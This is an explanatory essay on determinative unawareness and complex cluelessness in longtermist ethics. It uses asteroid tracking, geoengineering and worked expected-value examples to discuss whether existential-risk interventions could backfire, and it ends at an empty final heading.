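# Determinative unawareness and how efforts to reduce existential risk can backfire

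## Existential-risk interventions and the question of their sign

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly cited sources include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Governments, foundations and researchers who try to lower these risks usually assume that success would be good and that their efforts at least make it more likely. A few philosophers have questioned both assumptions. Their main worry is that the most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of, so a careful person could know every listed pro and con of a project and still have no idea whether it does more good than harm. Jim Buhler named this condition determinative unawareness in 2025.

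### A worked case: tracking asteroids

Asteroid tracking is a good first example because hardly anyone objects to it. In the 1990s, the US Congress funded a group of projects called the Space Guard Survey, which has since mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre at a cost of about $70 million. In *The scope of longtermism* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the survey to examine longtermism, roughly the thesis that in a great many decisions the best thing to do is whatever is best for the long-term future.

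The survey is an intervention: a deliberate action, policy or research programme, which one compares with what would happen without it. What would happen without it is the counterfactual, here a world in which nobody pays for the survey. Since nobody knows which future would follow from either choice, one compares expected values. Multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results, and take the difference:

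ΔEV = Σ P(w | intervention) · V(w) − Σ P(w | no intervention) · V(w)

Here w ranges over the possible futures, and V(w) is how good each one is. The intervention's sign is positive if ΔEV is above zero and negative if it is below.

Thorstad takes asteroids of this size to hit Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and supposes that the survey can predict impacts for one century only and that an undetected strike would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. Estimates of the expected number of future lives run from about 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. At the lowest estimate, the survey saves around 1,700 lives in expectation, at roughly $42,000 each, provided that a warning would let people avert the extinction. Thorstad gives about $7 per life, a figure that results from leaving out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. The best near-term charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so at the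 lowest estimate this error determines whether the survey beats a good charity. Correcting it makes the expected benefit 6,000 times smaller but doesn't change its sign.

Other mistakes can change the sign of the survey's effect. On the same inputs, the survey lowers the chance of human extinction over the century by less than two in ten billion. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions a worry that research on detecting asteroids will lead to research on deflecting them, and that the deflection technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids. If the survey added even a one-in-a-billion chance that someone would cause extinction this way, the harm would be about six times the benefit. The survey would then backfire by raising the risk it was meant to lower. An intervention also backfires if it makes the total outcome worse in some other way. The one-in-a-billion figure is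 invented, but nobody has a good way of getting a better one.

V(w) is also disputed. Some philosophers hold that humanity's survival has no value, or negative value, because humans could spread so much suffering and death. On those views, even a survey that works perfectly does no good or does harm.

### Uncertainty and two kinds of cluelessness

Ordinary uncertainty doesn't prevent someone from estimating expected value. A doctor choosing between two drugs doesn't know which one will help the patient, but knows the possible results and has trial data on how often each occurs. The doctor can use this information to estimate the expected value of each drug.

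James Lenman raised a harder worry in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong purely because of its consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates it with a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out one strand of the argument: consequentialism is false because, if it were true, it would be nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, and it is not nearly impossible to tell.

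The worry arises even when an act does not lead to someone like Hitler. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some of them conceive that day. The effects of the good deed then include everything that child does and everything that follows from it.

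Greaves argues that such effects don't fade with time, because the number of altered lives grows from generation to generation. The good and bad effects cancel out only in part. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the expected size of the running total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so 10,000 of them typically leave an imbalance about 80 to 100 times the size of a single one. The benefit of helping an old lady is small next to that, so nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

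We can still compare the two options by expected value, however. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they drop out of the comparison, even though the real effects won't cancel. Greaves calls such cases simple and considers them harmless.

Lenman had rejected the move because it relies on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. Without restrictions, the rule contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in n if they are a list of n colours. Greaves concedes this but argues that some restricted version of the rule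 must be right, since medical statistics depends on one, and that the mirror-image stories about the old lady are a very clear case for it. That seems a good answer where the two stories really do mirror each other. Lok Lam Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

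Complex cluelessness is the kind that Greaves does take seriously. It arises when three things hold of a pair of actions:

1. there is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first would tend to be substantially better;
2. there is some reason to think the same of the second;
3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The case for the nets rests on the deaths they prevent among young children. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for decades, because the surviving children later have children of their own and birth rates respond to lower child mortality. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and the effect could be larger than the direct benefit. Outside funding of health services might also weaken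 the pressure on governments to provide their own. None of these arguments has an exact opposite that cancels it out. An argument that the world has too many people is not the reverse of an argument that it has too few, and no sensible principle requires assigning equal probability to both sides whenever a debate is inconclusive.

A sceptic can reply that a rational person settles on some probabilities, computes expected values and acts on them. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but explores an alternative in which a person's beliefs consist of a set of probability distributions, and the best act can differ from one distribution to another.

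Efforts to reduce existential risk are more like distributing bed nets than helping an old lady across the road. For example, there is a specific reason to think that surveying asteroids encourages work on deflecting them, but no matching reason to think that ignoring asteroids does.

### Possibilities missing from the list

In all these cases somebody can at least state the considerations, which is not so in cases of unawareness. A person is unaware of a possible outcome if they have not conceived of it, or have done so only in rough outline. *Real World Problems* (2018), by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the economist John Quiggin, distinguishes restricted awareness, where a possibility is absent from a person's model of the decision, from coarse awareness, where the model includes it only as grouped with others.

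A member of Congress who had never thought of deflection technology would have had restricted awareness. If the same member had thought of "humanity survives the century", they would have had only coarse awareness of that outcome, since the phrase covers thousands of very different futures. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of "misaligned ASI takes over", where ASI is artificial superintelligence and "misaligned" means that its goals conflict with human ones. The ASI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it. Anyone who wants to value the outcome has to decide how likely each version is, including the versions they haven't thought of.

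Sorting possible futures into finer categories is of limited help. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories, each of which needs its own probability and value and still contains scenarios that nobody has spelled out. DiGiovanni argues that people can manage only a few such questions, too few to settle the balance of good and bad within each category.

Unawareness can produce complex cluelessness, but each can occur without the other. The dispute over population and bed nets would leave Greaves's donor clueless even if the donor had thought of every relevant consideration. People are unaware of countless possible effects of taking an aspirin, but they aren't clueless about whether to take one, because the goal is local, the setting is familiar, and the missing possibilities are very unlikely to change the answer.

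People can also be unaware of *options*, which is a different problem. Thorstad describes someone chased into a dead end by masked attackers. The person considers turning left, turning right or fighting, but doesn't think of breaking open a weak ventilation pipe, which would spray the attackers with steam. Many decision theorists think that such a person does nothing wrong by ignoring the pipe, because the options in a choice are those the chooser is aware of. The same goes for a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be a group of seventeen children whose treatment, on exactly the right days, would improve the whole course of history, but a donor choosing among half a dozen charities cannot be expected to find them.

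Thorstad uses unawareness of options to argue that longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. This kind of unawareness matters much less for the sign of an intervention, because a person who has overlooked the best option can still compare the others. The problem for existential-risk reduction is unawareness of outcomes, since a person who has overlooked a decisive outcome may judge the worse option to be better.

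### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

A project meant to lower the risk of extinction can fail in two ways. It might lower the risk without making the world better, or it might leave the risk unchanged or even raise it. These failures have different causes and call for different evidence. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), treats the first as a question of outcome robustness and the second as a question of implementation robustness, and credits the framework to Anni Leskelä. An argument for an intervention is robust in this sense to the extent that it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially ways of backfiring that nobody has discovered yet.

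Outcome robustness holds if moving the target variable in the intended direction, say by lowering the probability of extinction, would make the total outcome better. Implementation robustness holds if a project moves the target in that direction and does not change anything else in a way that might outweigh the gain.

DiGiovanni illustrates each failure with efforts to make AI safe. On outcomes, it is unclear whether a future in which humans colonise space is better than one in which misaligned AIs do, because both descriptions cover many different futures. Many people will balk at this claim, which assumes a standard of value that counts every being affected, anywhere and at any time. The comparison is much easier for someone who cares mainly about the people now alive.

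The worries about implementation do not depend on such a standard. Safety work might make AI companies complacent, raising the chance that AI takes power from humans, which would violate (i). Or it might raise the chance of extinction by another route, such as a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction, which would violate (ii).

The line between (i) and (ii) depends on how one defines the target. If the target is AI takeover, the war is a side effect. But if the target is existential risk as a whole, a war that could end humanity adds to the targeted risk, and (ii) covers little beyond effects on how good the future is if humanity survives. Implementation robustness then depends mostly on whether the project lowers total existential risk, counting all its effects.

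DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to establish one kind of robustness and assume the other. The asteroid survey's implementation, for example, looks unusually robust, deflection aside, because asteroids follow well-understood laws and do not react to being observed. But its outcome robustness is no better than that of any other project to prevent extinction, because it depends on whether humanity's long future would be good.

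### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom discussed what came to be known as crucial considerations, which would overturn a verdict about what to do rather than only adjust it, in a 2007 chapter on technological revolutions. He returned to them in 2014 in a talk on philanthropy and in the book *Superintelligence*. Brian Tomasik discussed the same problem in a 2015 essay on the cost-effectiveness of charities. Neither used the vocabulary of unawareness, which came from economics and decision theory. Simon Grant and John Quiggin, among others in those fields, were already modelling people who know that their list of possibilities is incomplete.

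Joe Roussos combined the two lines of work in a talk at an Oxford workshop in June 2021. Greaves and William MacAskill responded briefly to the problem in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper from the same year that reappeared in a 2025 collection. Thorstad wrote about unawareness on a blog in March 2025, and DiGiovanni published a series of posts on it that June. Buhler's October 2025 essay extended the challenge from particular projects to existential-risk reduction as a whole. It also introduced the term "determinative unawareness" for cases where outcomes we are unaware of determine which option is better.

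## When outcomes nobody has thought of decide the sign

In Buhler's main example, a donor called Lola is deciding whether to fund a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Lola is a longtermist, so she wants whatever is best for everyone over the whole future.

Even if Lola knew everything important that her donation would do to the climate and to politics over the next hundred years, she still couldn't decide, because a century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Knowing what it would do to the climate in the very long run wouldn't be enough either, because the donation has other effects, the most important of which probably concern the chance of an existential catastrophe. Geoengineering could change how well ecosystems withstand shocks, whether countries fight over resources, and which technologies humanity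 gets stuck with. These effects depend on long causal chains, and Lola has thought of only some of the links. Buhler argues that she has probably missed the ones that matter most.

Lola has some conflicting evidence about the unknown effects, so she can't assume that they cancel out. When people have intervened in the world with new technology, the unforeseen harms may have tended to outweigh the unforeseen benefits. On the other hand, people are prone to omission bias, which makes objections to acting come to mind more easily than objections to doing nothing. If this is true of Lola, the considerations she has missed would favour the campaign more than the ones on her list do. Both are rough generalisations, and she has no principled way to weigh one against the other, so she faces complex cluelessness.

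### What the definition leaves open

Buhler gives a formal definition in a footnote. In plain words, a person is in a state of determinative unawareness about a decision if their options have possible outcomes that:

1. the person is not aware of when choosing; and
2. would change how the options compare, by reasonable standards of value, if the person took them into account.

Read literally, this definition covers far too much. Someone choosing between two painkillers could be unaware of many horrible side effects of the better one. If they counted enough of those and none of its unknown benefits, the ranking would reverse. The definition makes sense only if we count all the unknown outcomes together, good and bad, each weighted by its probability.

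Even then, it can apply to someone who knows what to do. For example, a family might be choosing between an old house that would cost $200,000 to buy and renovate, going by the list of repairs, and an equally good new one for $220,000. They have never heard of many of the things that can go wrong in an old house. But their builder has renovated fifty houses like this one, and surprises added about $40,000 on average, while new houses rarely have any. Taking the surprises into account changes the ranking, so the family meets both conditions, but they aren't clueless, because they can tell from the builder's experience that they should buy the new house.

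A person is clueless only if they also lack any non-arbitrary estimate of the unknown outcomes that is precise enough to settle the ranking. Buhler uses "determinative unawareness" in two ways. In discussing Lola, Buhler takes it to mean that the known consequences would give her no guidance, however confident she was about them. Later, Buhler allows that determinative unawareness could be "unproblematic" if people found a sound way to estimate what they are missing. The second usage fits the formal definition better, and it separates the question of whether the unknown outcomes decide the sign from the question of whether anyone can tell which way they decide it.

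A made-up sum makes the difference clearer. Suppose the outcomes that a donor has thought of have a total probability of 0.8 and an average value of +10, compared with doing nothing. Everything else goes into a catch-all, a single entry that stands for every possibility not on the list. It has probability 0.2 and an average value of *c*. The expected value of the intervention is then:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *c* = 8 + 0.2*c*

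The total is positive if *c* is above −40 and negative if *c* is below −40. What the donor can conclude depends on how much they can say about *c*:

| What the donor can say about *c* | Expected value of the intervention | Do the unknown outcomes change the sign? | Can the donor tell the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −30 and +30 | +2 to +14 | No | Yes, positive |
| About −60, from a good track record | About −4 | Yes | Yes, negative |
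| Between −100 and +80 | −12 to +24 | They might | No |

Only the wide range makes the donor clueless. With the narrow range, the unawareness is not determinative, even though the donor knows almost nothing about what the catch-all contains. With the track record, the donor is in the same position as the family with the old house.

The sum also shows a limit to Buhler's claim about confidence. Being surer that the known outcomes are good doesn't help a donor facing the wide range, but a larger known benefit would. If the listed outcomes were worth +30 instead of +10, the total would run from +4 to +40, and the donor could go ahead. This helps longtermists little, because the outcomes in the catch-all could also affect the whole future. However large the listed benefit is, the list could be missing a harm of similar size.

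### Headaches, gifts and the whole future

Buhler treats unawareness as negligible when someone takes a pill for a headache or chooses a gift for an old friend. In the same kind of calculation for the headache, the catch-all for unknown outcomes might have a probability of one in a thousand. Those outcomes would then have to be, on average, about a thousand times as bad as the expected relief is good to make the pill not worth taking.

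DiGiovanni gives two reasons why a number as small as one in a thousand can be justified for everyday choices. People understand the mechanisms involved fairly well and get constant feedback on whether their understanding is right. They also have a long record of making such choices successfully, with mostly minor surprises. For example, someone who has bought presents for the same friend for twenty years knows roughly how badly a present can go wrong.

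Whether a case is harmless depends more on the goal than on the act. If somebody took the pill to improve the whole future of the universe, pharmacology and experience would be little help in judging whether it would work. Likewise, Buhler, following Roussos, counts the charity evaluator GiveWell among the harmless cases as long as it aims to produce short-term benefits for a particular population. A donor who gave to the same charities for the sake of the far future would be in Lola's position.

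But caring about everyone does not automatically make a person clueless. Someone who is convinced that human extinction would be terrible, all things considered, does not need a complete model of the future to know that they shouldn't press a button that is certain to cause it. It is much less clear whether they should lobby a government to spend more on nuclear security, since the lobbying could affect rival governments and other risks in many ways. The unknown outcomes become too important to ignore somewhere between these two cases, but it is hard to say where.

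### Is unawareness just missing information?

In section 7.2 of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness requires no deep change in how people calculate expected value. Buhler responded to the version in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

They begin with an objection to their own view. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, so they would have missed the enormous value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. The worry is that people today are in much the same position.

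The story of the medieval longtermists is a weaker example of an unknown outcome deciding the sign than it seems. They mainly missed a better option, and the story doesn't depend on any unforeseen effect of spreading Christianity. Gunpowder is a better example, since alchemists discovered it while looking for a way to live forever and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. DiGiovanni offers a more recent one. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, might want to speed up the development of superintelligence because it could prevent other catastrophes. After learning about the problem, they might decide that the project they had thought was their best was actually their worst.

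Greaves and MacAskill's first reply is that everybody reasons with simplified models, partly because nobody can think of every relevant distinction. Thinking of a new one might change the expected values and therefore the decision. But so might learning any other fact. A doctor who hasn't seen a test result may prescribe a drug that the result would have ruled out, and the prescription can still be rational. What matters to Greaves and MacAskill is whether a choice is rational *ex ante*, meaning in light of what the person could take into account at the time. (They also suggest including a catch-all, which leaves open how to value it.)

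This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a future discovery would show today's decisions to be irrational. By the same reasoning, the alchemists did nothing irrational. But Lola wants to know what she should believe now, given that she knows her list is incomplete. The comparison with the doctor doesn't help her with that, because the doctor knows what the test is for and roughly how often it comes back positive.

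Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can affect which probabilities and values are reasonable, but they maintain that their own numbers are reasonable. One is their estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI safety would reduce existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Elsewhere in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they call it overly pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. They may be right, but work that is more likely to succeed than to backfire can still increase the expected risk. For example, a project with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by two units raises it by 0.2 units in expectation.

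In a June 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni argues that the analogy fails because a person who is merely uncertain can specify the possible outcomes precisely, and so can see the tradeoffs between them. Suppose that option B saves two more lives than option A in world X, and that A saves one more life than B in world Y, which is three times as likely. A is better, because three chances to save one life are worth more than one chance to save two. Nobody can do this calculation if "world X" is only a coarse label like "misaligned ASI takes over".

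Grouping outcomes together isn't always a problem. A die can come to rest in countless positions, but a gambler cares only about the number on top, so six categories are enough. DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruists, by contrast, care about the welfare of every being at every time, and that no description a human can write specifies how much welfare there will be.

So the analogy does skip a step. Before anyone can calculate an expected value, they have to turn a rough description of an outcome into a number and justify that number. This may still be possible, since doctors can do it for "the patient recovers", which is also a rough description.

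One critic argues that people never have precise models even of simple real-life decisions, and presumably aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that two options become incomparable once the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the donor's sum, that happens when the defensible values of *c* fall on both sides of −40. This is a sensible test, and it makes the disagreement one of degree, because ordinary uncertainty gradually becomes Lola's predicament as the range of defensible values widens. The remaining dispute is over how wide that range is for real projects.

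Buhler looks for projects that would pass such a test, starting with the ones that longtermists consider safest. These projects preserve option value by keeping humanity's choices open, for instance by preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Buhler doubts that preventing extinction is outcome-robust, because nobody has shown to a sufficient standard that later generations would improve the future enough to outweigh any harm the effort causes.

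A longtermist who is unsure whether survival is good can't avoid the problem by working to prevent dictatorship instead, because that work would also change the chance of extinction. The same doubt applies to saving money or doing research for later generations, since someone who can't tell whether it is good that those generations exist can hardly be sure that it's good to equip them.

This seems right where the effect on extinction risk is large, but Buhler more or less assumes that it always is. A project that greatly reduced the chance of a permanent dictatorship but barely changed that of extinction might keep its sign, for the same reason that the donor with the narrow range could go ahead.

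Buhler also describes a kind of discovery that could help people learn about the sign without listing everything humanity might do. Suppose researchers found that civilisations likely to do more harm than good tend to die out before they industrialise. Humanity has already industrialised, so it would probably be one of the better ones, and that would be a reason to want it to survive. Nobody has found such an effect, and finding one wouldn't show whether a particular project makes survival more likely.

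Buhler and DiGiovanni also argue from history. People trying to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions, so there are probably more to find. The examples make it hard to believe that today's lists of considerations are complete. They are much weaker evidence of how often a carefully considered verdict gets reversed, since memorable reversals are easier to collect than verdicts that held up. DiGiovanni grants that this part of the dispute comes partly from different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries of backfire risks.

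Buhler places the burden of proof on longtermists, which is fair to the extent that they ask people for money or years of work on the grounds that a project does good overall. But anyone who says that the project's sign is unknowable is also making a claim about how wide the range of its plausible overall effects is. DiGiovanni accepts that the mere possibility of an overlooked outcome would not support that claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the missing considerations include important ones on both sides, and that nobody can tell which side outweighs the other.

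## Estimating the value of unknown outcomes

The donor's verdict depended on *c*, the average value of the catch-all. Reaching a verdict requires estimates of both *c* and the catch-all's probability, and the probability is easier to estimate.

Biologists have a similar problem when they catch beetles in a forest and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't seen. A standard estimate divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of beetles caught. If there are 12 such species among 200 beetles, the chance is about 6%. Because the estimate uses only how often new species have been turning up, it requires no knowledge of what the next one is like, but it also can't help predict whether that species will be harmless or destroy the forest.

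Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), describes economic models that treat decisions in a similar way, basing the catch-all's probability on how often the person has been surprised before. The book also distinguishes two meanings of "catch-all". The first is everything that a wiser observer would add to the person's list, which Steele and Stefánsson doubt belongs in a model of how the person reasons. The second is a placeholder for the kinds of things the person expects to find out later. The placeholder is easier to work with, but it leaves out outcomes that people will never discover, which longtermists also care about.

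To compare an intervention with doing nothing, one needs a probability and a value for each option:

ΔEV = ΔEV(listed outcomes) + (p₁c₁ − p₀c₀)

Here p₁ and c₁ are the catch-all's probability and average value if the intervention goes ahead, and p₀ and c₀ are the same quantities if it doesn't. (The donor's sum was simpler because it measured everything against doing nothing.) Most of what people don't know about the universe is the same either way and cancels out, leaving the difference in brackets. The four main proposals for estimating this difference are to assume that it is zero, to extrapolate from past surprises, to copy strategies that have worked before, and to trust an informed guess.

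### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

If we know nothing about the unknown outcomes, we seem to have no reason to expect them to favour acting over not acting, so p₁c₁ and p₀c₀ should be equal. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this argument to William MacAskill and to Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher. Greaves accepts much the same reasoning in the example of the old lady crossing the road.

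DiGiovanni objects that one can't keep assuming that unknown effects cancel out after discovering a new consideration. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences, starts with this assumption and then learns that public sympathy for AI systems might make it easier for a misaligned one to take power. This effect moves from the catch-all to the list of known effects, and the campaigner has to decide what the discovery implies about the rest of the catch-all. There may now be one fewer harm left to find, or campaigns like this may have many hidden harms, which would make the rest of the catch-all worse than it seemed. It would be a strange coincidence if these two arguments were exactly equally strong, so the campaigner can't go on assuming that the remaining unknown effects cancel out.

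The assumption could still have been reasonable at the start, just as someone who picks up a coin of unknown bias can reasonably give heads a 50% chance before the first toss and a different chance afterwards. But people working on existential risk have already discovered many considerations, good and bad, and each is some evidence about the ones they haven't discovered.

Defenders of the argument could say that this evidence averages out too. DiGiovanni replies, as Buhler does about Lola, that conflicting reasons needn't balance exactly. Even a slight imbalance matters because the stakes in the catch-all are so large. Suppose the listed outcomes favour a project by 8 units, and the catch-all is worth about 1,000 units under either option. If the two catch-all values differ by 1%, the difference is 10 units, which is enough to reverse the sign.

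### A biased sample of considerations

One can also treat the list of known considerations as a sample. If two thirds of them favour a project, perhaps about two thirds of the unknown ones do too. Pollsters reason this way, but they try to sample at random, and the way people come across considerations is far from random.

The omission bias that may affect Lola, for example, would leave too many of the benefits of acting in the catch-all. Personal interest often has the opposite effect, since someone who has spent ten years on a project, or whose salary depends on it, may be slow to think of ways it could do harm. Shared reading could skew the list either way, depending on what interested the first few people in a field. It also means that people in the field who agree may all have got the idea from the same source.

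Suppose someone has found 20 good considerations and 10 bad ones, all equally important. Very different situations could produce exactly that list:

| Chance of noticing each consideration | All considerations | On the list | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for good and bad alike | 67 good, 33 bad | 20 good, 10 bad | 47 good, 23 bad |
| 40% for good, 20% for bad | 50 good, 50 bad | 20 good, 10 bad | 30 good, 40 bad |
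| 20% for good, 40% for bad | 100 good, 25 bad | 20 good, 10 bad | 80 good, 15 bad |

If good considerations are easier to notice than bad ones, the project may be no better than doing nothing, even though the listed considerations favour it by two to one. The project is even better than it looks if the reverse is true.

People often respond by correcting for the biases they know about and assuming that the rest have no net effect. DiGiovanni thinks this is just the cancelling argument again, and that the direction of the net bias is indeterminate. That seems right if all we know is that there are biases in both directions. But we can also ask how strong a bias would have to be to make the full set of considerations negative. In this example, people would have to notice good considerations at more than twice the rate of bad ones. If the list were 20 to 1, they would have to notice them at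 more than twenty times the rate, which is hard to believe. So a very lopsided list deserves some trust if the considerations are of similar size. With existential risk they usually aren't, and a single large omission could outweigh everything on the list.

### Learning from past surprises

People can also look at how past unforeseen effects turned out. *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) works out part of the logic. It models a decision as a game, against other people or only against nature, in which a player sees only some of the possible moves.

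They first prove that a player who reasons only within their own picture of the game can never believe that they are unaware of anything, because every possibility they can consider is already in the picture. Grant and Quiggin therefore add a form of induction, in which experience supports a claim if the player believes it was true at some earlier point and doesn't believe it was ever false. A player who has been surprised can see that their earlier picture was incomplete, so experience supports the claim that their present one is incomplete too. Likewise, in a two-player game, a player who notices that the other is unaware of something has reason to suspect that they are too.

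This standard is easy to meet, and meeting it shows only that the catch-all probably contains something, not whether the contents are good or bad. In one of Grant and Quiggin's examples, the players can guess which it is, but only because of how the game works. A buyer hasn't thought of a lawsuit that would make a firm worth less, and the owner hasn't thought of an innovation that would make it worth more, so each thinks the sale is a good deal. But one side's gain is the other's loss. If the other side is keen to trade, the reason may well be something that would make the trade a bad one, so a sensible rule is to refuse. Decisions about asteroids or pandemics offer no such clue, because there is no trading partner whose keenness could provide it.

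Grant and Quiggin then apply the model to two kinds of decision, making opposite assumptions about surprises. In the first, a funder can pay for a development project with well-understood results or for one of several research projects, all of which look worse. The funder decides in advance how much apparent loss is acceptable, say $5 million, and picks the best-looking research project if it falls within that limit. Grant and Quiggin prove that this rule benefits the funder if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than the limit on average and tend to be bigger for the projects that already look better. They assume the surprises in research are never harmful.

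The other decision concerns the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators should hold back from poorly understood risks. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret it as a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises. In its strong form, the rule excludes any option open to such surprises when a safe alternative is available. Grant and Quiggin show that following it is worthwhile if and only if the option the regulator would otherwise have chosen is worse than the safe one, once we count everything the regulator doesn't know. This doesn't help someone who is trying to find out which of the two is better. In the 2012 paper they write that ordinary risk analysis is too favorable to poorly understood risks "if most surprises are unpleasant", but they give no figures on whether most are.

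The outcomes people overlook can be good or bad. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and never considers that it might become a pest itself and eat native plants instead. The moth ate the cactus, but some other attempts at biological pest control in Australia ended badly. In Iceland, the people who built the first hydropower plant in 1904 chose hydropower over imported coal without knowing that climate change was one of the best reasons to do so.

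These examples are too selective to show what surprises are worth on average, as are the reversals in Buhler's and DiGiovanni's argument from history. A proper estimate would need a set of policies chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, a record of what the planners expected, and a measurement of every effect they missed. Even this might not be enough, because a few very large surprises could determine the average. Suppose that 99% of surprises are worth +1 and 1% are worth −500. The average is about −4, but a study of 50 surprises would have a 60% chance of including only those worth +1, which would give an estimated average of +1.

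Any such data might also fail to cover the kind of case longtermists need. Buhler argues that their reference class is close to empty, because nobody has seen how a past policy affected the whole future. We can judge the Icelandic plant by its emissions over a century, but not by its effects on the world in the year 10,000. Grant and Quiggin raise a related doubt. They suggest that people may act as if they have thought of everything relevant when the rest of a problem is simple enough, which tends to happen near the end of a game. Longtermists are very far from that point, because they have the whole future to consider.

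Data on past surprises would be much more useful to a donor who cares mainly about the next fifty years.

### The altruist of 1800

Tomasik suggests another way to use history. Someone in 1800 who wanted to do as much good as possible couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or factory farming, but they might have guessed that promoting peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone was worthwhile. Those still look like good choices, so perhaps they are good choices for us too. This proposal is attractive because nobody has to estimate what is in the catch-all. They only have to find strategies that have done well in spite of it.

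DiGiovanni agrees that this is evidence but thinks it is weak. Over the past two centuries, human welfare has depended mostly on human biology and familiar social and economic forces, so even though there were plenty of surprises, it isn't very surprising that peace remained useful. The welfare of everyone over the whole future might depend on things with no counterpart in the 19th century, such as how superintelligent AIs settle other galaxies. Buhler adds that even if promoting peace in 1800 has done more good than harm so far, we don't know that this will still be true once all its later effects are counted. We do know more than people did in 1800, but Buhler compares this advantage to starting a swim to Greenland from the southern tip of Argentina instead of Antarctica.

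The example is flawed even on the scale of two centuries, because Tomasik chose the strategies knowing what happened next. A fair test would cover every strategy a thoughtful person in 1800 might have picked, including those that failed. Peace and wisdom are also goals rather than interventions. Someone who wanted peace in 1800 still had to decide whether to support Napoleon or his enemies.

The hard part of shaping the distant future is knowing that your effect on it is good. Longtermists sometimes point out that people have had lasting effects on purpose, as when Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia that grew for two centuries. But a lasting effect can be easy to produce. Tarsney (2023) notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* that if you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, you can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million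 years.

DiGiovanni credits the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano with a further argument for simple strategies. The case for promoting peace takes one or two steps, while most ways that promoting peace could backfire involve long chains of events, and each long chain is unlikely. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, a chain of five has a 33% chance. But there are far more long chains than short ones, which weakens the argument. If every extra step tripled the number of possible effects, the expected number that actually occur would grow by a factor of 2.4 with each step, and the long chains would matter more in total. Ignoring them would require a reason to think that they roughly cancel out or that they are improbable even taken together.

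### Why slight evidence may not settle the matter

Weak evidence is better than none. If the example of 1800 favours promoting peace even a little, and nobody can tell whether the other considerations, taken together, favour or oppose it, then it seems that we should promote peace.

This would be correct if the two options otherwise had exactly the same expected value, because any improvement to one, however small, would then make it the better choice. But the donor with the wide range for *c* isn't in that position. The donor's project was worth somewhere between −12 and +24, and one unit of extra evidence in its favour moves the range to between −11 and +25, so the donor still can't tell whether the value is positive or negative.

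Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and a musician usually still can't choose if lawyers earn an extra $100 a year, which shows that they didn't regard the two careers as exactly equally good. In 2012, Miriam Schoenfield applied the idea to beliefs. If a large body of evidence points in both directions and we have no precise way to weigh it, one more small piece doesn't justify taking a side.

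How much this rules out depends on what counts as mild. An improvement of 13 units would settle the donor's choice, because the range would then run from +1 to +37. Buhler admits having no proof that longtermists lack evidence that strong, and thinks the most promising next step is to work out what such evidence would look like.

### Best guesses and forecasting

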